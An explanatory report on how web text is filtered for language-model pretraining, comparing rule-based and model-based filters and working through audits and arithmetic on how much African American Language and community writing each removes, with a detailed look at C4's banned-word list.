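# Rule-based and model-based filters for web training text, and which removes more minority-dialect and community writing

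## How web pages are filtered before training

During pretraining, large language models learn by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. Reflection, a developer of openly released models, trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Much of the text for such models comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers discard most of that archive, including spam, shop listings, error messages, duplicates and pages in languages they do not want. They use automatic filters because nobody can read billions of pages.

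Some filters are fixed rules, such as a list of banned words, and others are trained models that score each page. Both kinds discard writing that many people would want to keep, and they can remove disproportionately more writing in dialects of English, from blogs and forums, and by or about minority groups. It is hard to tell which kind removes more of this writing, partly because the same pages go through both in sequence.

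### From the crawl to the training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that starts with some 252.6 billion pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, dated 2013 to 2024. A program strips the HTML code and keeps the readable text. The pipeline removes pages whose web address contains a banned word or belongs to a known spam or adult site. The remaining pages, which might include a six-sentence post on a local forum, must be neither too short nor too long, contain enough letters and not too many symbols, and avoid heavy repetition. Another step deletes single lines such as "read more" and drops any page that has almost nothing left.

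Next, a language detector estimates the probability that the text is English, and the page must score at least 0.65. Finally, a page fails if it has fewer than five sentences, or if a fifth of its sentences look suspect, for instance because they contain many capitalised words. The forum post passes by one sentence.

The 38.7 billion surviving pages included many copies. The Olmo developers removed exact copies, then near-copies that differed only in a header or footer, then long passages that recurred across pages, which left 9.7 billion pages. They used quality scores only after this step. One classifier scored each page, another assigned it to one of 24 topics, and the developers divided each topic into 20 bands by score. The band determined how often a page appeared in training. In an example from the report, the lowest 40 percent of pages are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven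 times.

| Step in Olmo 3 | Kind | Pages removed (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Web-address lists | Rule | 2.3 |
| Length limits | Rule | 103.4 |
| Symbol and letter limits | Rule | 56.5 |
| Repetition limits | Rule | 32.1 |
| Line clean-up | Rule | 7.1 |
| English detector | Model | 6.2 |
| Sentence checks | Rule | 9.3 |
| Duplicate removal | Text matching | about 29 |
| Mixing by topic and quality score | Mostly model | at least 6.5 |

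The rules removed roughly 210 billion pages and the models roughly 13 billion. These totals are a poor guide to which kind of filter is stricter, because a page that several filters would remove is counted only under the first. The mixing step discarded about two thirds of the pages that reached it, a larger share than any single rule removed.

*Olmo 3* notes that the order of the rules and the English detector does not affect which pages survive, so running the slow detector late saves computing time. In that pipeline, the detector removed 2.4 percent of the original pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that for Dolma, an earlier open corpus, an English detector with a more lenient cutoff of 0.5 removed 61.7 percent of web pages. Much of the difference is probably due to when the detector ran in each pipeline.

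Other developers order the steps differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs the English detector straight after text extraction, then removes exact duplicates, which cuts 184.9 billion pages to 41.4 billion, and applies the web-address lists last. In *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers of a German-first model ordered their steps to discard as much as possible early, so that the later, more compute-heavy steps had less to process.

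### Rules, models and their purposes

A heuristic filter uses a fixed rule to remove pages or lines. A model-based filter uses a trained model to score each page, and developers then remove the pages below a cutoff or sample them less often. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) uses a heuristic filter that keeps documents of 50 to 100,000 words and a model-based English detector that keeps those that score 0.65 or more.

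Rule-based and model-based filters both compare a number with a threshold. Anyone can check a rule's result by, for example, recounting the words on a rejected page. A model's score comes from patterns in its training examples, and no written rule explains why a page got 0.64. However, *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* points out that rules measure only surface features of a text: counts, repetitions, ratios, and the presence of a given word.

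Some pipelines combine rule-based and model-based filtering. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a single quality score combines rule-like signals, such as the share of letters in the expected script, with a score from a small language model. Text removed by such a filter can't be attributed to the rules or the model alone.

People also often sort filters by purpose, which is easy to confuse with whether a filter uses rules or a model. A filter may select for language, select for quality or exclude harmful text, and either rules or a model can serve each purpose.

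Language filtering usually relies on a detector, but it can also use simple rules. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes how the developers of an Arabic model first discarded pages without Arabic letters, then used a detection model to verify the language. For languages with little text online, such as Uyghur, choosing pages by web address can be more reliable than using a classifier.

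Quality is the vaguest purpose of filtering. Rule-based quality filters include length limits and readability formulas. *GneissWeb*, by IBM researchers (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), adopts a formula that adds the number of words to the number of words with three letters or fewer, then divides by the number of sentences. A high score marks a page as hard to read. The score depends on punctuation, even though the formula has no term for dialect or community. A 40-word forum post with 16 short words scores 14 if its writer uses four full stops and 56 if the writer uses one. Model-based quality filters use a classifier or a related method, which the next part explains.

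Harm filtering commonly uses lists of web addresses, lists of words, or classifiers, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). C4's word filter removes a whole page for a single banned word, whereas the filter in *From Data to Device* acts only when listed words pass a threshold of half a percent. Toxicity classifiers learn from human labels. Jigsaw's Perspective API, the classifier in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), learned from forum comments that annotators had marked for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared seven harm-filtering strategies and found that they caught widely different kinds of content.

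Distinguishing filters by their purpose helps identify why a text was removed. For example, if a language filter wrongly removes a dialect post as "not English", a better quality classifier would not bring it back.

### How a model scores quality

The most common design is a quality classifier. Developers collect a reference corpus, meaning text they have decided to treat as good, such as Wikipedia, and a sample of ordinary web text. They train a small model to tell the two apart, run it over the whole crawl and keep the top-scoring share. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what the score amounts to when the classifier works perfectly:

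score = P(page in reference corpus) / [P(page in reference corpus) + P(page in ordinary web text)]

A page four times as probable in the reference corpus as on the ordinary web scores 0.8, and one a quarter as probable scores 0.2. Because the score depends only on this ratio, a dialect is not penalized just for being rare. Its pages score lower when the dialect is rarer in the reference corpus than on the web at large, which seems likely when the reference corpus is an encyclopedia.

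The ratio also makes the classifier favour pages unlike the ordinary web as much as pages like the reference corpus, so a page can score well without closely resembling the reference corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues found that, with some reference corpora, models trained on the most strictly selected pages predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

A second design uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a small language model predicts a text. If the model gives the N words of a page the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. CCNet, a widely copied pipeline, trained its small models on Wikipedia and sorted pages by perplexity. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions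 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that filtering this way mainly preserves Standard American English in the third person and in a neutral, semi-formal register. A first-person forum post is therefore at a disadvantage even when its grammar and spelling are standard.

The third design uses a large language model's ratings to train a smaller classifier. Emami Gohari and colleagues had a large model rate 600,000 web pages from 1 to 5 for educational value. They used 10,000 pages rated 4 or higher and 190,000 synthetic textbook-style documents as good examples, and 200,000 pages rated 2 or lower as bad ones. A small, fast classifier trained on these examples could then score trillions of tokens with little compute. The standard of quality comes from the wording of the prompt and what the large model associates with it.

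### Dialect writing and community writing

African American Language (AAL) is the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. In AAL, "he be working late" means that he habitually works late. White Mainstream English (WME), the variety usually treated as standard, does not mark this distinction on the verb. Minority-dialect text is text on any subject written in a variety such as AAL. Community content is what members of a group write, in any variety, for one another or about their lives, such as forum posts, personal blogs, and fan writing.

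Minority-dialect writing and community writing overlap, but plenty of text belongs to only one of these categories. A page of sexual-health advice by and for queer readers may be in standard English, while a post in African American Language (AAL) may be only about last night's football. Word lists may remove the health page. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier research which found that such lists suppress non-pornographic text from queer people and sex educators. The football post contains no listed word, but a language detector may give it a low English score, and a small model trained on Wikipedia will probably assign it a low probability because of its grammar.

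Audits do not always isolate the effect of dialect or of community authorship. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tests filters on African American Language from several sources, including hip hop lyrics. Dialect and profanity often occur together in those lyrics, so either might explain a low score. Stranisci and colleagues study sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin, but people outside the groups mentioned may have written any of them. One sentence, written in standard English and apparently from a film review, praises characters who include a drag queen. Automated systems flagged it, but the human annotators would have kept it.

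### Three meanings of "removes more"

Suppose a crawl holds a million pages, 10,000 of them written by members of some group, and three filters run separately on the full crawl. The figures below are invented.

| Filter | All pages removed | Group's pages removed | Removal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule | 600,000 (60%) | 4,000 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Quality classifier | 300,000 (30%) | 5,000 (50%) | 1.67 |
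| Blocklist | 20,000 (2%) | 1,000 (10%) | 5.0 |

Which filter removes more depends on the measure. The length rule removes the most pages in total. The quality classifier has the highest removal rate for the group, which is the share of the group's pages removed. The blocklist has the highest removal ratio, which is the group's removal rate divided by the rate for all pages (or for a comparison group). The removal rate is the better measure of how much of the group's writing is left, while the ratio is the better measure of unequal treatment.

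A quality classifier's removal rate depends on the cutoff chosen for it, and cutoffs vary widely. Emami Gohari and colleagues put the loss at around 90 percent for recent datasets that rely on a single model-based filter. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.99 for English detectors. In their own comparison, Lucy and colleagues mostly set the model-based filters to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages but left the rules at their published thresholds, so the overall removal rates of the two kinds of filter cannot be compared directly.

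The ratio of a group's removal rate to the overall removal rate depends partly on the cutoff, because no group can lose more than all of its pages. A filter that removes 2 percent of all pages can reach a ratio of 50, while one that removes 90 percent can never exceed 1.11. If the second filter removes 99 percent of a group's pages, the ratio is only 1.1, even though the filter keeps 1 percent of the group's pages and 10 percent of the crawl as a whole.

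## How researchers measure who is removed

### From page counts to shares of the corpus

To compare filters, a researcher counts a group's pages before and after each one. The counts give the removal rate (pages removed / pages before filtering) and the removal ratio (the group's removal rate / the overall rate). They also give the group's share of the corpus after filtering:

new share = old share × group's keep rate / overall keep rate

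The keep rate is one minus the removal rate. In the invented crawl above, the group wrote 1 percent of the pages. The quality classifier kept 50 percent of the group's pages and 70 percent of all pages, so the group's share fell to 1 × 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71 percent. The blocklist had a removal ratio of 5 but lowered the share only to 1 × 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92 percent, because it removed few pages of any kind. The length rule raised the share to 1.5 percent, even though it removed 4,000 of the group's 10,000 pages.

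When filters run in sequence, a researcher can apply the share formula once per filter, but only with keep rates measured on the pages that reach that filter. Keep rates measured on the full crawl can't be combined this way because two filters often remove the same pages. When developers repeat high-scoring pages, as in Olmo 3, the formula uses the average number of copies per page instead of the keep rate.

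Counting the group's pages is harder than the arithmetic, because a web page seldom records who wrote it, let alone in which dialect.

### A dialect detector built from tweets and census data

Two of the main audits of AAL in web text use the same dialect detector, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started with 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million had coordinates that matched a US census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

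For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up what percentage of residents in the block group it was sent from were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged the percentages over each user's tweets. Someone who tweeted only from a block group that was 70 percent Black and 30 percent white would get 0.7 for Black, 0.3 for white and zero for the other two. They treat these numbers as a rough proxy for the user and the neighbourhood, and warn that reading them as the probability of the user's race takes strong assumptions.

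Next they fitted a topic model, a statistical model that explains each text as a mixture of "topics". A topic here is a list that gives a probability to every word in a vocabulary of 191,873 words, and there is one topic for each census category. The model assumes that every tweet has its own mixture, which tends to resemble the user's census numbers but can depart from them. To fit it, a program repeatedly reassigns each word in each tweet to a topic k, with a probability proportional to

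(how common the word is in topic k) × (n_k + 10c_k) / (n + 10)

where n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is the number of those currently in topic k, and c_k is the user's census number for that category. The tens give the census numbers the same weight as ten words of text. Tweets in the researchers' samples averaged about nine words, so neighbourhood and wording had similar influence on a typical tweet's mixture. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could still end up mainly in the white topic if its words pointed that way.

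Web pages have no coordinates, so the detector drops the census numbers when it scores new text and starts from an equal weight of 1/16 for each topic. It divides each word among the four topics according to how common the word is in each and how the text's other words have been divided. It repeats this until the shares stabilize, then averages them over all the words to get four scores that add up to 1. A few distinctive words can therefore shift neutral words toward their topic. Suppose that a text has five words. Three have gone to the African American topic and one to the white topic, and the fifth is equally common in all four. The African American topic's share of the fifth word is (3 + 1/16) / (4 + 4/16) = 0.72.

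The result estimates what share of a text's words came from the African American topic, though researchers usually call it the probability that the text is in AAL. The detector also ignores word order, so it treats "he be working late" as four separate words and cannot recognise the grammar.

On Twitter, the topics do correspond to AAL. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAL pronunciation, and 30 were at least as likely in the African American topic as outside it. "Sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as likely. Habitual "be" before a verb was about 12 times as common among users whose language was strongly aligned with the African American topic as among users whose language was aligned with the white topic. However, AAL constructions became more frequent as scores rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, then less frequent, perhaps because the highest-scoring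 tweets were shorter.

The Asian topic worked badly. Its correlation with users' census numbers was only 0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three topics, and it included words from foreign languages. Later researchers label it "other".

### What three AAL speakers found on C4 pages

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used the detector to study C4, an open corpus made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. They labelled every page with its highest-scoring variety, both in the finished corpus and in a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed the pages that appear only in the second version, so comparing the label counts gives a removal rate for each variety. They measured dialect rather than author identity, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable to determine. Because the scores for the four varieties add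 up to 1, a page can be labelled AAL with a score just above 0.25.

The detector was trained on tweets, and web pages are longer and more varied. So for *Data Caricatures*, Nicholas Deas and colleagues had three annotators read 1,054 C4 texts that the detector had scored 0.5 or higher. All three described themselves as native AAL speakers and had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. They rated each text on a four-point scale for whether it had identifiable features of AAL. When these ratings were reduced to yes or no, the annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

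| Detector's AAL score | Pages in C4 | Texts with AAL features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

Most of the texts had no AAL features, and labels were less likely to be correct at higher scores. When each score band is weighted by its number of pages, about 42 percent of the pages that scored 0.5 or more would have AAL features. Many researchers use a cutoff of 0.8 as a precaution, but above 0.8 the share is only 30 percent.

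Many of the mislabelled texts were lists of search terms and artist names, such as Lil Wayne, that resemble the vocabulary of AAL. A detector that ignores word order cannot distinguish a list of rappers from a conversation about them. Such lists also contain few of the ordinary words that would lower the score, which may be why errors were most common among the highest-scoring texts. Other mislabelled texts were in different varieties of English.

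Even texts correctly labeled as AAL were often not written by AAL speakers. Annotators thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51 percent of the texts with AAL features in the finished corpus. Most of these did not seem to be written by humans, and some of the rest came from companies' social media accounts.

The annotators read only text that scored 0.5 or higher. AAL is the most likely label for 280,604 pages in C4, but only about 60,000 pages scored that high. Nobody knows how accurate the label is for the remaining pages, nearly four fifths of the total, or how many AAL pages the detector missed.

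### How wrong labels distort a removal rate

Precision is the share of labelled pages that really belong to the group. When some labels are wrong, the removal rate that a researcher observes is a weighted average:

observed rate = precision × true rate + (1 − precision) × rate for wrongly labelled pages

Suppose precision is 40 percent and most of the wrongly labelled pages are lists of search terms. A rule against repetition would catch many of those lists. The removal rates below are again invented.

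| Filter | AAL pages removed | Wrongly labelled pages removed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition rule | 20% | 90% | 62% |
| Quality classifier | 50% | 40% | 44% |

The classifier removes two and a half times as much AAL as the repetition rule, but the rule appears to remove more. Wrong labels can therefore reverse a comparison between a rule and a model, even when both are tested on the same pages and labels.

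Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = [observed rate − (1 − precision) × rate for wrongly labelled pages] / precision

This correction requires the removal rate of the wrongly labelled pages, so someone has to identify those pages first. A researcher who knew only the precision and the observed rate of 62 percent could narrow the true rate only to between 5 and 100 percent.

Researchers can narrow the range for the true removal rate by reading samples of both the removed and the kept pages. If AAL labels are correct more often among the removed pages, then the filter removes real AAL pages at a higher rate than mislabelled ones, and the observed removal rate is too low. Annotators for *Data Caricatures* found AAL in a larger share of the AAL-labelled pages that C4's blocklist removed than of those it kept.

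### Texts with the same meaning in two dialects

Researchers can also test a filter on pairs of texts that have the same meaning, one in African American Language (AAL) and one in White Mainstream English. If the AAL version gets a lower score, the topic cannot be the reason.

*Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020) introduced ParallelAAVE, a widely used collection of pairs. The researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite 2,019 AAL tweets in standard English. Native AAL speakers checked a sample of 156 pairs and judged that the rewrite kept the tweet's meaning in 90 percent of them.

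Groenwold and colleagues built the collection to study text generation, and it is better for testing some filters than others. All the tweets scored at least 0.999 on the detector of Blodgett and colleagues, so the collection overrepresents the most distinctive wording and includes any tweets that the detector mislabelled. The tweets average 21 words, so a length rule such as MobileLLM-R2's 50-word minimum would remove both halves of a typical pair and the test would show no difference. Groenwold and colleagues told the workers to replace the n-word but keep swear words that were not specific to AAL. A blocklist that includes the n-word would therefore remove only the AAL half of some pairs, because of that word rather than the grammar.

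*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a newer collection of 17,479 tweets. The collection's developers had a language model translate each tweet into standard English and then back into AAL, which let them check whether the meaning survived. The model's safety filter blocked ten tweets.

Other pairs start from standard English. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for 189 grammatical features that turn standard English into any of 50 dialects. The program always applies a rule if linguists have recorded the feature as obligatory in the dialect, 60 percent of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30 percent of the time if it is rare. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the AAL rules turn "She is always studying" into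 "She always be studying".

Each rule works separately, so researchers can identify which feature lowers a score. They can also use such pairs to infer how a perplexity filter might behave. Pan and colleagues measured the perplexity of exam and search questions with a model trained on FineWeb, an open web corpus. Perplexity rose substantially when they rewrote the questions in other dialects, most of all in Singaporean English. A filter that removes high-perplexity pages would probably penalise those versions.

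Speakers of ten dialects checked 92 of the rules for *Multi-VALUE* and found each one accurate more than 81 percent of the time. However, only one of the 72 annotators spoke urban AAL. The rules also change grammar but not spelling, so they do not produce forms such as "iont" for "I don't", which are common in AAL tweets. They may therefore make a filter look fairer than it is. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models lost more accuracy on human-written AAL than on AAL produced by these rules. *EnDive* (2025) instead used GPT-4o to rewrite texts in five dialects, after showing it three examples of each from a linguistic database. The resulting text is less mechanical, but its accuracy depends on how well GPT-4o can write the dialect.

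Pairing also breaks the natural link between how people write and what they write about. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) therefore uses 400 unpaired tweets by real speakers in its tests. A filter on a real crawl responds to wording and subject together, so pairs can show that dialect alone lowers a score, but not how many AAL pages a filter removes.

### Finding groups without a dialect label

Dialect labels are little help in identifying community writing in standard English, so researchers look for other signs of who wrote a page or whom it is about. Lucy and colleagues used people's descriptions of themselves on their own websites, but left out race and gender because people seldom state them there.

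Identity terms are easier to find. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns related to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured the link between each one and removal with a statistic called pointwise mutual information. This is the logarithm of a removal ratio:

log [P(term and removed) / (P(term) × P(removed))] = log [removal rate of pages with the term / overall removal rate]

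The natural logarithm of a removal ratio of 5 is about 1.6, and that of a ratio of 1 is zero. A news report on a same-sex marriage bill counts as a mention, while a gay couple's blog about their kitchen may not.

Stranisci and colleagues also linked people's names to Wikidata, an open database, to find their gender and country of birth. This method finds sentences that name a woman without using the word "woman", but only if she is well known enough to have an entry.

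People have to read the removed pages to tell whether a removal was a mistake, because none of these methods can show that. Dodge and colleagues did so for a random sample of 50 pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". A sample this small gives imprecise results. For example, if readers found 20 of 50 pages harmless, the true share could plausibly be from 28 to 54 percent.

Human readers also disagree about which sentences to keep. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and gave the same answer 85 percent of the time. But both wanted to keep most of the sentences, so they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Stranisci and colleagues also deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the sample's percentages may not hold for removed text in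 general.

### Why average scores are not removal rates

Some audits of model-based filters report a group's average score. *Data Caricatures* standardises each filter's scores, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, before comparing averages. This makes filters with different scales comparable, but it does not show how many pages each filter would remove.

Suppose a classifier gives every AAL page a score of 0.45. It gives half the WME pages 0.9 and the other half 0.2, for an average of 0.55. If the filter removes pages that score below 0.3, it removes half the WME pages and none of the AAL pages, even though AAL has the lower average. If the cutoff is 0.5, it removes all the AAL pages and still only half the WME pages.

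Groups with similar average scores can have very different removal rates, because a filter removes only the pages that score below its cutoff. To calculate a removal rate, a researcher has to choose a cutoff, either the one a developer used or a percentile such as the lowest-scoring tenth.

### Why researchers measure before training

Many finished models handle AAL badly, but testing them doesn't show whether filtering is the cause. Pan and colleagues took yes-or-no questions that three models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them with the AAL rules. The models then got 5 to 14 percent of them wrong. That comparison exaggerates the gap because it counts new errors but not new correct answers. When the researchers included questions that the models had originally got wrong, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. They suggest that a shortage of dialect text in training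 data could be the cause, but they did not test this.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for the source of such gaps at several stages of building and using a model. The first was tokenization, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. In ParallelAAVE, the AAL tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word than the standard versions. When Yang split the input to nine models into single characters, the accuracy gap on reasoning problems narrowed in four and widened in five. How tokenizers split AAL at the time of use therefore does not explain the whole gap.

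Yang also examined nine models that had only been pretrained, and all of them predicted AAL less well than matching text in standard English. The average gap was 0.56 nats per token, which means they gave the actual next token a probability about 43 percent lower. The study then compared gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model. Gradients for the AAL and standard versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Randomly deleting 15 percent of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

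Later stages also showed gaps between dialects. Yang tested ten reward models, which score answers to guide further training, and eight showed a dialect preference. The models tended to favour standard English in algorithm problems and AAL in logic problems. In the final test, accuracy on reasoning problems was about 3 percentage points lower in AAL than in standard English.

None of these gaps can be traced to a filter. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that, without controlled training experiments, the study cannot identify when the disparities arise. A model might find AAL hard to predict because filters removed it, because the crawl contained little of it, or because the developers drew heavily on sources such as textbooks. Separating these causes would require training at least two models that differ only in the filter, which is expensive for large models and impossible for outsiders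 when a company keeps its training data private, as *Data Caricatures* notes of GPT-4o and Llama 3.

Running a filter over labelled pages takes far less computation than training a model. It shows directly which pages the filter removes, regardless of what else the developers did, but not how much worse a model becomes when trained without them.

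## C4's banned-word list

In 2019, Google engineers built C4 to train a language model called T5 and published C4's rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Dodge and colleagues later released a copy of the corpus made without the banned-word rule, which lets researchers measure that rule's effect on its own.

### The rules

The engineers started with text from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They found that most of it was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, and they cleaned it with these rules:

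- Keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
- Drop any line that contains the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
- Drop any page with fewer than five sentences.
- Drop any page that contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, which is common in code and rare in prose.
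- Drop any page that contains a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
- Keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appears more than once.

They also dropped pages to which a language detector gave less than a 0.99 probability of being English.

The engineers justified the rules by saying that offensive language, placeholder text and source code were unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying, such as summarising news articles and answering questions.

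| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion |

C4's word list removed 30 million English pages, and its other rules removed about 700 million. Dodge and colleagues measured dialect and identity only for the word list, so their results leave out about 96 percent of the pages that C4's rules discarded.

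### A list made for search suggestions

The list began at Shutterstock, a stock-image company. In its notes to *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company says it uses the words to filter search suggestions and recommendations, and that it chose them by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It acknowledges that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures and languages, and it invites anyone to add words. The list has over 400 words, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*.

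C4 removes a whole page if it contains a single word on the list. Because "sex" is on the list, C4 removes a 3,000-word article on sex discrimination for mentioning its subject once. A one-word test is reasonable for search suggestions, because one word can make such a short phrase unsuitable and a mistake does the user little harm.

The list is more likely to remove long pages because they have more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and such words occur at random, a 100-word page has a 1 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 5,000-word page has a 39 percent chance. In C4, the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving pages about 430, so the list removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text. Fan fiction and long forum threads would probably be removed more often for this reason alone, though Dodge and colleagues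 did not count them.

The list also affected T5's vocabulary, the set of words and word pieces into which the model splits text. The engineers built the English part from the filtered text, so it lacks the listed words. Dodge and colleagues note that T5 has to split "sex" into "s" and "ex".

### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed. They used an algorithm to group the pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, giving more weight to words that few other pages used. Only 16 clusters were largely sexual, and these held 31 percent of the sampled pages. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

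The topics of the remaining 69 percent suggest that many of these pages used a listed word in an ordinary sense. A guide for new parents, for example, might mention a baby's sex. Not all of the removals were mistakes, though, since some clusters consisted of hate speech and a cluster about health could include a few sexual pages.

Among the researchers' 22 identity patterns, words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had a stronger link with removal than words for race and ethnicity. Pornography probably accounts for part of this link, because pornographic pages use some of the same words. Dodge and colleagues read samples of the removed pages and found that 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. If they read 50 pages for each word, the true shares could plausibly be 13 to 35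 percent for "lesbian" and 24 to 50 percent for "gay".

Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind of content the engineers wanted to remove. The harmless ones included pages about same-sex marriage and dating. The phrase "same-sex marriage" alone is enough to remove a page if the filter treats the hyphen as a word break.

### Removal rates by dialect

Comparing the dialect detector's labels in the two copies gave Dodge and colleagues a removal rate for each variety of English.

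| Detector's label | Pages removed by the list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American Language | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list removed AAL-labelled pages at 6.8 times the rate for White-aligned pages, and it removed Hispanic-aligned pages at 5.2 times the White-aligned rate. In absolute numbers, it removed the most White-aligned pages (more than 20 million) and the fewest AAL-labelled pages (fewer than 200,000), because the crawl contained so few AAL-labelled pages.

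Slurs may explain part of the gap. The list includes a form of the n-word that some Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues cite research in which people found the word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, but a filter that matches words can't distinguish between the two.

For *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues later found 447,032 AAL-labelled pages in the copy of C4 made without the list and 280,604 in the finished corpus, a loss of 37 percent, compared with 42 percent in the earlier count. The list removed about 8 percent of all pages, so the removal ratio is 4.9. Both teams used the same detector and the same copies of C4, and *Data Caricatures* does not explain the difference in their results.

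AAL-labelled pages were also scarce before the list ran. In the recount, they fell from 0.113 percent of the corpus to 0.077 percent. Even if every page the list removed were restored, only about one page in 900 would be labelled AAL. Most of the scarcity must come from C4's other filters, from the makeup of the crawl, or from AAL pages that the detector misses.

### Correcting the 42 percent for wrong labels

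The 42 percent includes many pages that the detector mislabelled. If 40 percent of the labelled pages are really AAL, roughly what the annotators for *Data Caricatures* found, the correction from the previous part becomes

true rate = (42% − 0.6 × rate for mislabelled pages) / 0.4

| Assumed rate for mislabelled pages | True rate for AAL pages |
|---|---|
| 3.3% | 100% |
| 7.6% (same as all pages) | 94% |
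| 25% | 68% |
| 42% | 42% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 70% | 0% |

The correction alone allows any true rate from 0 to 100 percent. It would be surprising if the banned-word list removed few of the mislabelled pages, because many of them list rap artists and search terms, which may well include profanity. If it removed a very high share of them, that would conflict with the annotators' finding that AAL was more common among the removed pages.

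This finding narrows the range. Three quarters of the texts in the annotators' sample came from the finished corpus, so we assume that the 40 percent applies to the pages the list keeps. Of every 100 AAL-labelled pages, the list removes 42 and keeps 58, so 23.2 of the kept pages are really AAL. The share among the removed pages is at least as high, so between 16.8 and 42 of them are really AAL. The true removal rate is therefore between 16.8 / (16.8 + 23.2) = 42 percent and 42 / (42 + 23.2) = 64 percent.

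The upper limit is less certain than the lower one because the annotators did not read the low-scoring pages, which make up most of the total. If only 20 percent of the kept pages were really AAL, the upper limit would rise to 78 percent. The lower limit stays at 42 percent whatever that share is, as long as AAL is at least as common among the removed pages as among the kept ones. Wrong labels therefore probably make the list's effect on AAL look smaller than it is.

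### Lyrics and grammar

Hip hop lyrics could explain the losses, since many contain listed words. Deas and colleagues searched the AAL-labelled pages for any run of eight tokens that also appeared in a large collection of lyrics. They found matches in nearly 15 percent of the pages in the copy without the list and in 12 percent of those in the finished corpus. Excluding these pages lowers the removal rate only from 37 to about 35 percent. Lyrics probably contribute more than this, because the collection was incomplete and the search missed lines with altered spelling.

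The list also changed which features of AAL remained. Deas and colleagues used a second detector, which looks for 17 grammatical constructions and is reliable for trends in large collections but not for single texts. Every construction was less common in the finished corpus than in the copy made without the list. The zero copula, which means leaving out "is" or "are" (as in "he running"), was the most common construction in that copy but much rarer in the finished corpus, where the constructions also ranked differently.

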